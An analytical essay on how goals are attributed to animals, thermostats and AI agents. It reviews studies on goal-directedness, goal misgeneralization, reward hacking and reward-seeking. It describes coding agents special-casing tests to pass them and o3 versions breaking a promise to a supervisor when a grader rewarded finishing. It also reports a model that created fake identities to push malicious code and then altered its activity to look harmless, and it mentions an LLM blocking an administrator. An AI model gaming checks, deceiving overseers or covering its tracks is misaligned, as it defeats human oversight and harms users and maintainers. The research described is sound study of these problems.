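A thermostat starts with the heater off, then switches it on after every cold reading and off after every warm one. In one possible environment, a coin toss determines each reading, and each step brings success with probability 1/2 as long as the thermostat has never broken its rule. After one wrong action, success becomes impossible. A thermostat that always follows the rule will eventually succeed with probability 1, while one that gets only three chances at success before its first mistake will succeed with probability 1 − (1/2)³ =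 7/8. So only the thermostat that always follows the rule is optimal. But by changing the rule, we could make a similar environment in which only a broken thermostat that never turns the heater off is optimal.

McGregor and colleagues prove that for every deterministic system there is an environment where it is the only optimal system, and that no such environment exists for a system that acts at random. Suppose a device switches a heater on or off by tossing a coin. Its chance of success averages the chances of success of the fixed switching patterns the coin could produce. If that average is as high as possible, some fixed pattern must do just as well, so the coin-tosser is never the only optimal system.

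This second half of the result assumes that any policy is available. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use a puzzle about an absent-minded driver to show an exception for systems without memory. In a simple version, the driver must take the second of two identical exits to get home but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best plan is to toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

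The goal we attribute to a system also affects which beliefs we should attribute to it. McGregor and colleagues imagine a system whose first step, nine times in ten, brings success and leads to situation X. Otherwise it brings no success and leads to situation Y. The system can't tell X from Y. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y, action B would bring the first. Only the first success counts, so the system should always choose B. An observer who thought it wanted as many successes as possible might conclude that it believed it was in Y, although it is usually in X.

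So we can't distinguish agents from other things just by showing that their behaviour is optimal for some goal. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge whether one attribution is better than another. They doubt that it would often help to explain an agent's behaviour by saying it believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does.

### How much a goal helps prediction

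MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much assuming that a system has a particular goal improves our predictions of its behaviour. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. We first choose a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. We then work out what a mouse with this goal would do. We can't assume that it would always turn towards the cheese, because a mouse may want cheese and be bad at finding it.

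They therefore consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything more about the mouse. For a single choice, this gives each action a probability proportional to

e^(β × expected utility of the action)

where β measures how consistently the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, uses whichever β predicts the mouse best. If *q* is the probability that this prediction gave to the action the mouse took, and there are *n* possible actions, then

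score = average of [log *q* − log (1/*n*)]

The second term is what we would get by guessing at random. For a series of choices, we add up the scores.

Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, because this makes the predicted probability of turning towards the cheese 2 ÷ (2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average of log *q* is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gives log (1/2) = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats, because MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. In base 2, it is 0.28 bits.

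| How often the mouse turns towards the cheese | Score in nats | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The last row may be surprising, but a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time is as predictable as one that seeks it as often, and a negative β captures this. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign in front of such scores, but they omit it for simplicity.

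We can extend their example to compare a local goal with a distal one. Suppose that eating the cheese raises the mouse's chance of surviving the winter from 30 to 60 per cent. If the utility is survival, the mouse still scores 0.19, because a larger β makes up for the smaller difference between the options, so the two goals predict its movements equally well. Now suppose that cheese on the left is always spoilt and lowers the chance of survival from 30 per cent to zero, and that the mouse still turns towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, whichever side it is on. The score for cheese is still 0.19, but the score for survival is 0, because no value of β predicts the mouse's turns better than a coin toss. The mouse is then like Adler's mutant bacteria, which swam towards a sugar they couldn't use.

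MacDermott and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a system's actions are connected to a remote outcome only through certain nearer outcomes. If we allow any utility function over these outcomes, the system scores at least as high on this measure for the nearer outcomes as for the remote one. For example, if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, evidence that it has a goal for next week is also evidence that it has one for tomorrow.

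The measure can also favour a narrower goal than the one a system was optimal for. MacDermott and colleagues simulated a grid with a cliff along one edge and calculated the best policy for reaching a goal area of one to four squares. As the area grew, the policy's score for the goal of reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. But the score stayed high when a neural network searched for the utility function that best fitted the policy. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well.

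The scores depend heavily on which outcomes we consider. If we treat a system's own actions as its goal, every deterministic system gets the highest possible score, much as McGregor and colleagues would expect. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it wouldn't be very informative to measure how strongly a language model is directed at the text it produces.

### Missing cheese and black holes

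Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on a mouse in a grid with cheese. If the cheese is removed, no path is better than another for getting cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that is wandering. A stone can't move, so we can't tell whether it wants cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes, so we can't tell whether it was trying to.

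The score in all these cases is 0, since the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard object that every mouse scores 0 in the grid without cheese, so the score doesn't show that a particular mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They treat the score as a measure of evidence and accept that a system may have a goal even when we have no evidence of it. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole raised the same problem, and the remedy is similar, in that we can test whether the mouse wants cheese by putting some in the grid.

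Their objection about how finely we should specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by replacing the cheese with bread or feeding the mouse beforehand, as the devaluation experiments did with rats. But each test rules out only some of the candidates, and we can always add another condition to those that remain. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a language model that blocks an administrator's access to its server. People responsible for the server would want to know whether the model would block everyone or only this administrator, and they couldn't learn this from one incident.

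Agents that respond to each other raise a further problem. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, the first mouse has to consider what the second expects it to do, and so on. Methods exist for calculating the best strategies in such games, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Since artificial agents increasingly deal with people and with other agents, this problem limits the measure more than the black hole does.

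Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that when we measure goal-directedness, we learn only how well a formal model fits a system. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents. They accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear. A follower of Dennett could agree with most of this, because Dennett judged attributions of goals by their usefulness.

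### Competence and effort

A mouse that wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell may score no higher than one with a good sense of smell and little interest in cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these cases. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

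goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Everitt and colleagues gave language models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, so it needed several to get a good estimate. Suppose two blocks picked at random would make a 15-centimetre tower on average, and the model would reach 17 centimetres if it measured as carefully as it can. If it actually reaches 16, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5.

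To estimate what a model could do, researchers gave it each part of the task separately. They recorded how accurately it estimated the height of a single block when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that accurately. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes despite random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia extracts.

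Most models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went on without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring performance up to what the models were capable of. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something fairly stable about them. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the most recent models.

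This separates goal pursuit from skill. On one task, no model performed perfectly, but two came close to the best their abilities allowed. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the approach might handle the stone and the black hole. For both, the best possible result is the same as the random one, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, which seems the right answer.

The method works only for tasks that divide naturally into parts, and it assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. It also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that measures each block once might be doing very well at a different goal, brevity.

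### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues argue more generally that a system has agency only relative to a *reference frame*. On the account they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in light of that goal. They argue that we must make a choice before checking any of these conditions. If a man is feeling his way with a stick, we can draw his boundary to include the stick or leave it out. If a wall collapses when a wrecking ball hits it, whether the wall is the source of that action depends on which causes we include. A program that always gives the same response to the same input can be described as adjusting to its inputs or as following a fixed rule.

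They call such choices arbitrary but suggest that some frames may be more useful for prediction than others. They have not yet defined a frame precisely or proved the claim formally.

Even if the claim is true, it doesn't follow that we can attribute agency however we like. A passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and both statements are correct. Physicists also have a rule for converting speeds from one frame to the other, but nobody has given one for agency, so the comparison is limited.

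Some facts about a system, however, stay the same when we change the frame. The heater whose thermostat hangs above a lit candle is succeeding if we count only the temperature at the sensor, which the system holds at 20 °C, and failing if we count the temperature of the house. In either frame, the heater will come on if somebody blows out the candle, because the connection between the sensor and the heater is the same.

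### Looking inside

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers could find an agent's goals by examining its internal states. Two systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is evidence against the possibility of a single detector that works on any network, but a researcher who studies one network in detail doesn't need one.

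In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one model in detail, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They had it move through square grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. In a text prompt, they showed it the whole grid, with one symbol per square, and asked it to take the shortest route to a goal square, one move at a time. The grids ranged from open spaces to mazes, and the model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids.

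The model made more wrong moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Its performance changed little when Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. So its moves seem to have depended on the layout and not on a preference for, say, the top left corner.

They then trained *probes*, small programs that read information from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. One probe produced a rough map of the grid by predicting what was in each square. On 11 × 11 grids, it was right about 70 per cent of the time, and 75.7 per cent at best. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, was right 39.1 per cent of the time on the same grids. The better probe nearly always marked the goal's true square as a goal, but often marked neighbouring squares too. When limited to a single square, it was off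 by less than two steps on average.

Arghal and colleagues could then check whether the model's mistakes made sense on its own map. On average, 58 per cent of moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map, so they suggest that a substantial share of the failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The idea is good, because an agent with false beliefs can pursue its goal and still go the wrong way.

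But the figure needs some caution, because two of the four directions in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves would fit a slightly misplaced map by chance. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87 per cent of the model's moves fitted the real grid, against 82.5 per cent for the decoded one. Most moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. The decoded map is probably an imprecise copy of whatever guided the moves, and the model could still read the real grid in its prompt. Arghal and colleagues found a better fit when they considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal, although some improvement is to be expected when a move has to fit only one of them.

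The model wrote out some reasoning before choosing a move. Afterwards, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. That probe predicted the next five moves together better before the reasoning, but even then it got all five right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would almost never get all five right, but routes often run straight for several squares, so a probe that predicted one move and repeated it would also do better than chance. The model seems to have used information about the layout to choose the next step, with at most a rough plan for the rest.

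A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so the correct move differed. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. The model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, either for the grid or for the point just before the answer. But copying every layer for the grid is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is nearly the same as giving it the other answer. The experiment confirms that the move depends on the grid, but it doesn't locate the part of the model that holds the goal.

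The tests covered one model, set to low reasoning effort, in grids it could see completely. When Arghal and colleagues hid part of the grid, the model kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends, and so did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model. They left out partly hidden grids because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the ability to reach the goal or weren't pursuing it.

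### A detour to a useless key

In another experiment, the agent had to collect a key to open a door that blocked the way to the goal. It succeeded in all 100 attempts. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one of them had a key on it, the agent picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

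If we only want to *predict* these detours, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose would help. A utility function that valued both keys and the goal square would probably predict the agent's moves better than one that valued only the goal square, and the difference in their scores would measure how much better. The attributions that McGregor and colleagues study also suit this purpose, since they only have to fit what the system does.

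Calling the detour a mistake requires a standard of success, which these methods don't provide. MacDermott and colleagues give the same score to a mouse that usually gets the cheese and one that usually avoids it. Everitt and colleagues do measure how far a model falls short of a standard, but they take that standard from the task they set. The prompt in the key experiment was to take the fewest possible steps, so a detour is a mistake by that standard.

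To *explain* the detours, we have to know what they depend on, which is a question about the agent's functional organisation. Comparing grids with and without a key is a start, because it shows that the key makes a difference. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt they print for these grids also describes keys and doors, and tells the agent to fetch the key first if a door is in the way. They could delete those sentences from the prompt when there is no door. If the detours stopped, the instructions would be the more likely cause. If they continued, researchers would have a reason to look for the association inside the model, and could then check whether removing it made the agent ignore the key.

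## Whose standard applies to an artificial agent

If an agent is prompted to take the fewest possible steps, fetching a useless key is a mistake by the prompt's standard. But the prompt is only one source of standards. The company that built the agent trained it using some other measure, and may have published its own account of how the agent should behave. The agent may also represent a goal that matches none of these.

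### Four standards for one repair

Suppose a program counts the days between two dates but treats every February as having 28 days. A programmer notices the fault and writes a test that checks the number of days from 28 February to 1 March 2024. The correct answer is two, because 2024 was a leap year, but the program returns one, so the test fails. She gives the code to an AI coding agent and types "Make the tests pass". The agent adds a line that returns two for those exact dates. All the tests now pass, but the program will still give the wrong answer for the same dates in 2028.

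Whether the agent has succeeded depends on which standard we use. One standard is the *training objective*, the quantity by which the company adjusted the agent during training. Let's assume this was a reward of 1 if all the tests in an exercise passed and 0 if any failed. The company may also have stated that it intends the agent to write working software. The other two standards are the programmer's instruction and any goal that the agent itself represents.

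| Standard | What it requires here | Verdict on the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | All the tests pass | Success |
| Developer's stated intention | The program counts days correctly | Failure |
| User's instruction | "Make the tests pass" | Success by her words, failure by what she probably wanted |
| Goal the agent represents | Depends on the agent | Unknown until someone investigates |

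The first verdict depends on which tests the company's exercises included. If they had also included tests that the agent couldn't see, the same trick would usually have earned 0. The third verdict depends on the programmer's situation. If she only needs the program to get through a demonstration in ten minutes, the added line may be just what she wants, although the company would still disapprove. More generally, Fourie (2025) argues in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that people impose different ends on an AI system through training, deployment and use, and that these ends can conflict.

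To find out about the fourth standard, the programmer could tell the agent that a colleague will check other leap years. An agent that aims at correct dates would have repaired the function without this warning. An agent that aims at passing whatever checks there are should now repair it properly. An agent with a fixed habit of special-casing (writing in the answer to a particular test) would probably add another line like the first. The last two agents could have made identical edits before the warning, and would then have done equally well by the other three standards.

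### The training objective as a distal goal

Companies train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called a grader scores what the agent does and a training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one of the simplest versions, each action changes the agent's internal numbers as follows:

change = learning rate × reward × direction that makes this action more likely

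The reward is a multiplier that determines how far the procedure moves the numbers. The agent doesn't have to detect the reward or know that it exists.

If special-casing and genuine repairs always pass the tests, both score 1, and on average training favours neither. But if special-casing passes nine times in ten and genuine repairs, which are harder to get right, pass only six times in ten, training will make special-casing more common. The training objective therefore helps explain how the agent came to special-case tests. Once training stops, the objective affects the agent only through the numbers that training set, much as past selection affects a bacterium only through the parts it now has.

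*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) uses this mechanism to argue against people who expected very capable agents to seek reward for its own sake. Some of them seemed to think this followed from the definition of reinforcement learning. Turner's argument is that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent gets a reward for eating pizza, those computations were probably about pizza, so training strengthens a tendency to seek pizza. Training would strengthen a tendency to seek reward only if thoughts about reward were already helping the agent earn it.

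Turner called an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He thought training would not generally produce such agents. In 2023 he added that his essay was about one family of methods, which includes the formula above.

His argument shows that an agent doesn't have to pursue the quantity that shaped it, but some agents still might. If an agent already knows about graders, and thinking about them helps it score well, the same mechanism will strengthen those thoughts. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* separates the measure used to adjust an agent during learning from the state of the world that the agent acts to bring about. The two can coincide, but someone has to check whether they do.

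### An agent that runs past the coin

In the same year, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported experiments in which the two clearly differed. The best known uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else is rewarded.

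During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It reached the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

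In the training levels, "go to the coin", "go to the wall" and "go right" all led to the same behaviour. To separate the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. They also examined the *critic*, a part of the system that estimates during training how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the part that chose the moves and the part that evaluated them had learned different substitutes for the coin.

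In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It kept collecting keys, which had been a means to the reward in training, even though half of them were now useless.

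If we judge the CoinRun agent by its training objective, it fails whenever it misses the coin. But the objective was the same in training and in the test, so it can't explain why the agent succeeded in one and failed in the other. An explanation has to mention that the agent goes right and that the coin was on the right during training. When the coin was placed at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

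### Models that have learned about graders

These experiments are dated in that the CoinRun agent was a small network that learned one game from its pixels and could not have represented its grader. A modern language model is trained on a great deal of text about how companies train language models, so it could represent its training objective.

By 2025, language models were often finding ways to score well without doing what their users wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. When people asked Turner whether this meant that reward was the optimisation target after all, he answered in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that it didn't. By his original definition, special-casing a test isn't enough to make an agent a reward optimiser, because it might do the same where no reward was available. One commenter on the essay partly agreed, suggesting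 that OpenAI's model o3 wants to "solve the task", at least in some coding contexts, but that what it treats as the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested o3 more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so their results don't describe the o3 that the public used.

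Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they gave two copies of a model different beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and similar documents. In one set of documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. The other set reverses these preferences. The choice of quotation marks does not affect how the code runs. If both copies tend to follow the grader, their code will differ, and the researchers use the size of that difference to measure reward-seeking. The documents never describe an AI obeying the grader, so the models could not simply copy that behaviour. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

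Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly on average than earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. The average rose whether the documents set the grader against the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little between earlier and later versions.

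Højmark and colleagues then tested a more consequential choice. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped the grader's and the leadership's preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
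|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high when the grader rewarded finishing, or (87/13) ÷ (9/91). The early version's odds were about twice as high.

The right-hand column bears on Turner's definition. In those cases the late version usually kept its promise, even though this meant leaving the task unfinished and going against the leadership's wishes. This looks very much like choosing reward without the task over the task without reward. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model was acting on implanted beliefs in a few artificial situations. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the result makes it hard to maintain that the grader never becomes part of what guides a trained agent.

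Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from the AI company Anthropic, which found that its model Claude Fable 5 has internal states related to graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these states, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preference on a neutral point of coding style rose from 33 percentage points before the cheating training to 86 after it. In another, it rose only from 2 to 15.

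The coding agent's training objective and its represented goal may therefore turn out to be similar. But we would have to find that out by studying the agent, because we couldn't infer it from the fact that the company used the objective to train it.

### How far training resembles natural selection

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people, whom evolution shaped for reproduction but who mostly care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they have. The comparison holds in an important respect, because selection and training both preserve whatever accompanied success in the past. The CoinRun agent executes what it has learned much as an organism executes its adaptations. One reason to expect this is that an agent with limited experience may do better at a distant goal if it learns to pursue a nearer one, as Satinder Singh and colleagues pointed out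 in 2010. An animal can learn from every meal, but it may get only a few chances to learn from reproducing.

The comparison between evolution and training is misleading in other respects. Selection changes a population over many generations, while training repeatedly adjusts a single network. *Two notions of a goal* adds that babies are born with very few target states, such as suckling, and acquire the rest from feedback during their lives. That would make a child's learning a better comparison for reinforcement learning than evolution. But people keep learning while they act, whereas many artificial agents act only after their training has ended.

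Training also relies on a measurement, which can be wrong. The line that special-cases the date test would earn full reward without fixing the fault the test was meant to detect. Evolution has no counterpart, since an animal can't achieve reproductive success by appearing to have offspring.

The difference that matters most for explaining behaviour is that a language model can represent its grader, whereas a bacterium cannot represent its own fitness. Fitness therefore cannot be a goal that guides the bacterium from within, but a language model in some cases seems to act on what it expects the grader to reward. This makes a training objective more likely than fitness to change from a distal standard into part of the mechanism that produces behaviour.

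### Is any of these standards the agent's own?

If the agent represents the grader's approval as a goal, that goal still came from a training procedure that people designed. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether such a goal could ever be the agent's own.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, say that an artificial agent could not have a standard of its own. They apply the organisational account, on which a system's own norms come from having to keep itself alive, and conclude that machines, which don't have to do this, have only the purposes that people impose on them. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Barandiaran and Almendros similarly concluded that current language models are not agents, using conditions for agency that include norms set by a system's own conditions of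 existence.

The claim about machines is true of the coding agent, which doesn't fall apart if it leaves the date function broken. The premise that a system's own norms must rest on its survival is weaker. A hunger striker has a goal that is surely her own, though pursuing it may kill her. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that only a living being could have come to care about a cause that much. That may be right so far, but all our clear examples of caring are living things, so they can't show whether caring requires life. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) describes how theories of this general kind start with systems that everyone accepts as agents and base their requirements on how those systems are built. Philosophers who start from adult humans tend to require reasoning, and those who start from organisms tend to require life or something like it.

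A future machine might also have to maintain itself. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) accept the contrast between imposed and internal purposes, but treat it as one of several dimensions and don't think it is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin starts from learning instead. He builds on Fred Dretske's idea that a system can act for reasons if it has learned to respond selectively to its circumstances. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning is also sensitive to how an action changes what the system encounters next, so the system learns to use its actions to get good results over a whole episode. He concludes that systems trained in this way are agents, while systems that only learn to give better answers to separate inputs are not.

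The most questionable premise is that a function acquired through learning belongs to the learner even when someone else chose what to reward. Someone else's choice can't settle the matter by itself. Breeders selected a sheepdog's ancestors for herding and a shepherd trained the dog, but we still say the dog wants to get the sheep into the pen. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the dog was alive and had wants before anybody trained it. Even if Butlin is right, his view may not help the programmer. If the coding agent's training gave it a function, that function may be to pass tests, and the added line fulfils it perfectly.

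Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, argues that newer AI agents have "synthetic teleology", an engineered capacity to generate and regulate goals by evaluating themselves. Haidemariam assumes that these agents revise their goals as well as their actions, and that a purpose can belong to a system because the system maintains it, regardless of who first supplied it. On this view, the purposes of such agents do not come from designers' intentions, past selection or a fixed reward.

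Haidemariam's argument is doubtful where it moves from revising some goals to revising the purpose they serve. A coding agent may drop the subgoal of rewriting a function and decide to special-case a test instead. To do so, it needs some way of judging that the new subgoal is better, and that may come straight from its instructions or training. Similarly, many home heating systems have a timer that lowers the thermostat's setting at night. The system as a whole changes its own target, but the residents supplied the reason. Haidemariam would need to show that an agent can also revise its most basic criteria, and do so for reasons that nobody built in.

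Fourie's 2025 paper accepts that the ends of artefacts come from outside and asks what follows from them. It concerns *instrumental goals*, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which may help a system achieve many different ends. Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which covers whatever must be the case if some end is to be achieved. If you want a house, you need bricks and beams. Similarly, if people train a system for long projects and put it where resources are scarce, getting resources may become necessary even though nobody asked for it. Fourie concludes that such goals are features of complex artefacts, which people should manage and can't expect to eliminate like bugs. (He allows that some arise by accident, when training, users and surroundings combine in ways nobody foresaw.)

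Fourie's argument depends on the premise that a system will tend to do what its imposed end requires, which is the argument's weakest point. In CoinRun, the agent had to touch the coin to get the reward, yet it usually ran past the coin. The argument is therefore much stronger for agents that represent a goal and plan for it than for agents that have only learned what used to work.

### What to expect in new conditions

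The programmer can't settle most of this before she decides whether to trust the agent with the company's payroll, and she may not need to. Two agents could have the same training objective, developer and instruction, yet one repairs the date function and the other adds a special case just to pass the test. She therefore can't tell from those standards which agent she has.

Knowing what the agent's behaviour depends on would help her more. In CoinRun, a few levels with the coin elsewhere exposed the agent's habit of going right, and training on such levels mostly removed it. Højmark and colleagues warn that this remedy may not work on a reward-seeker. If developers add exercises that reward genuine repairs, a reward-seeker will make them and score as well as an agent that cares about working software. The two may behave differently only when the reward-seeker thinks nobody is checking or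 expects the checker to want something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that seeking reward on the current task is only one of several motivations that could lead an agent to do well in training, and that these motivations carry different risks.

A machine can pursue an outcome persistently wherever its standards come from, so people dealing with one should not be reassured even if Jaeger and colleagues are right that it has no purposes of its own. In his 2026 paper, Fourie recounts a report by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that was unreleased at the time. During a cyber-security test, the model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to get one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.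 The maintainer would have needed to know how the model would react to a refusal, and that did not depend on whether the model's goal was its own.
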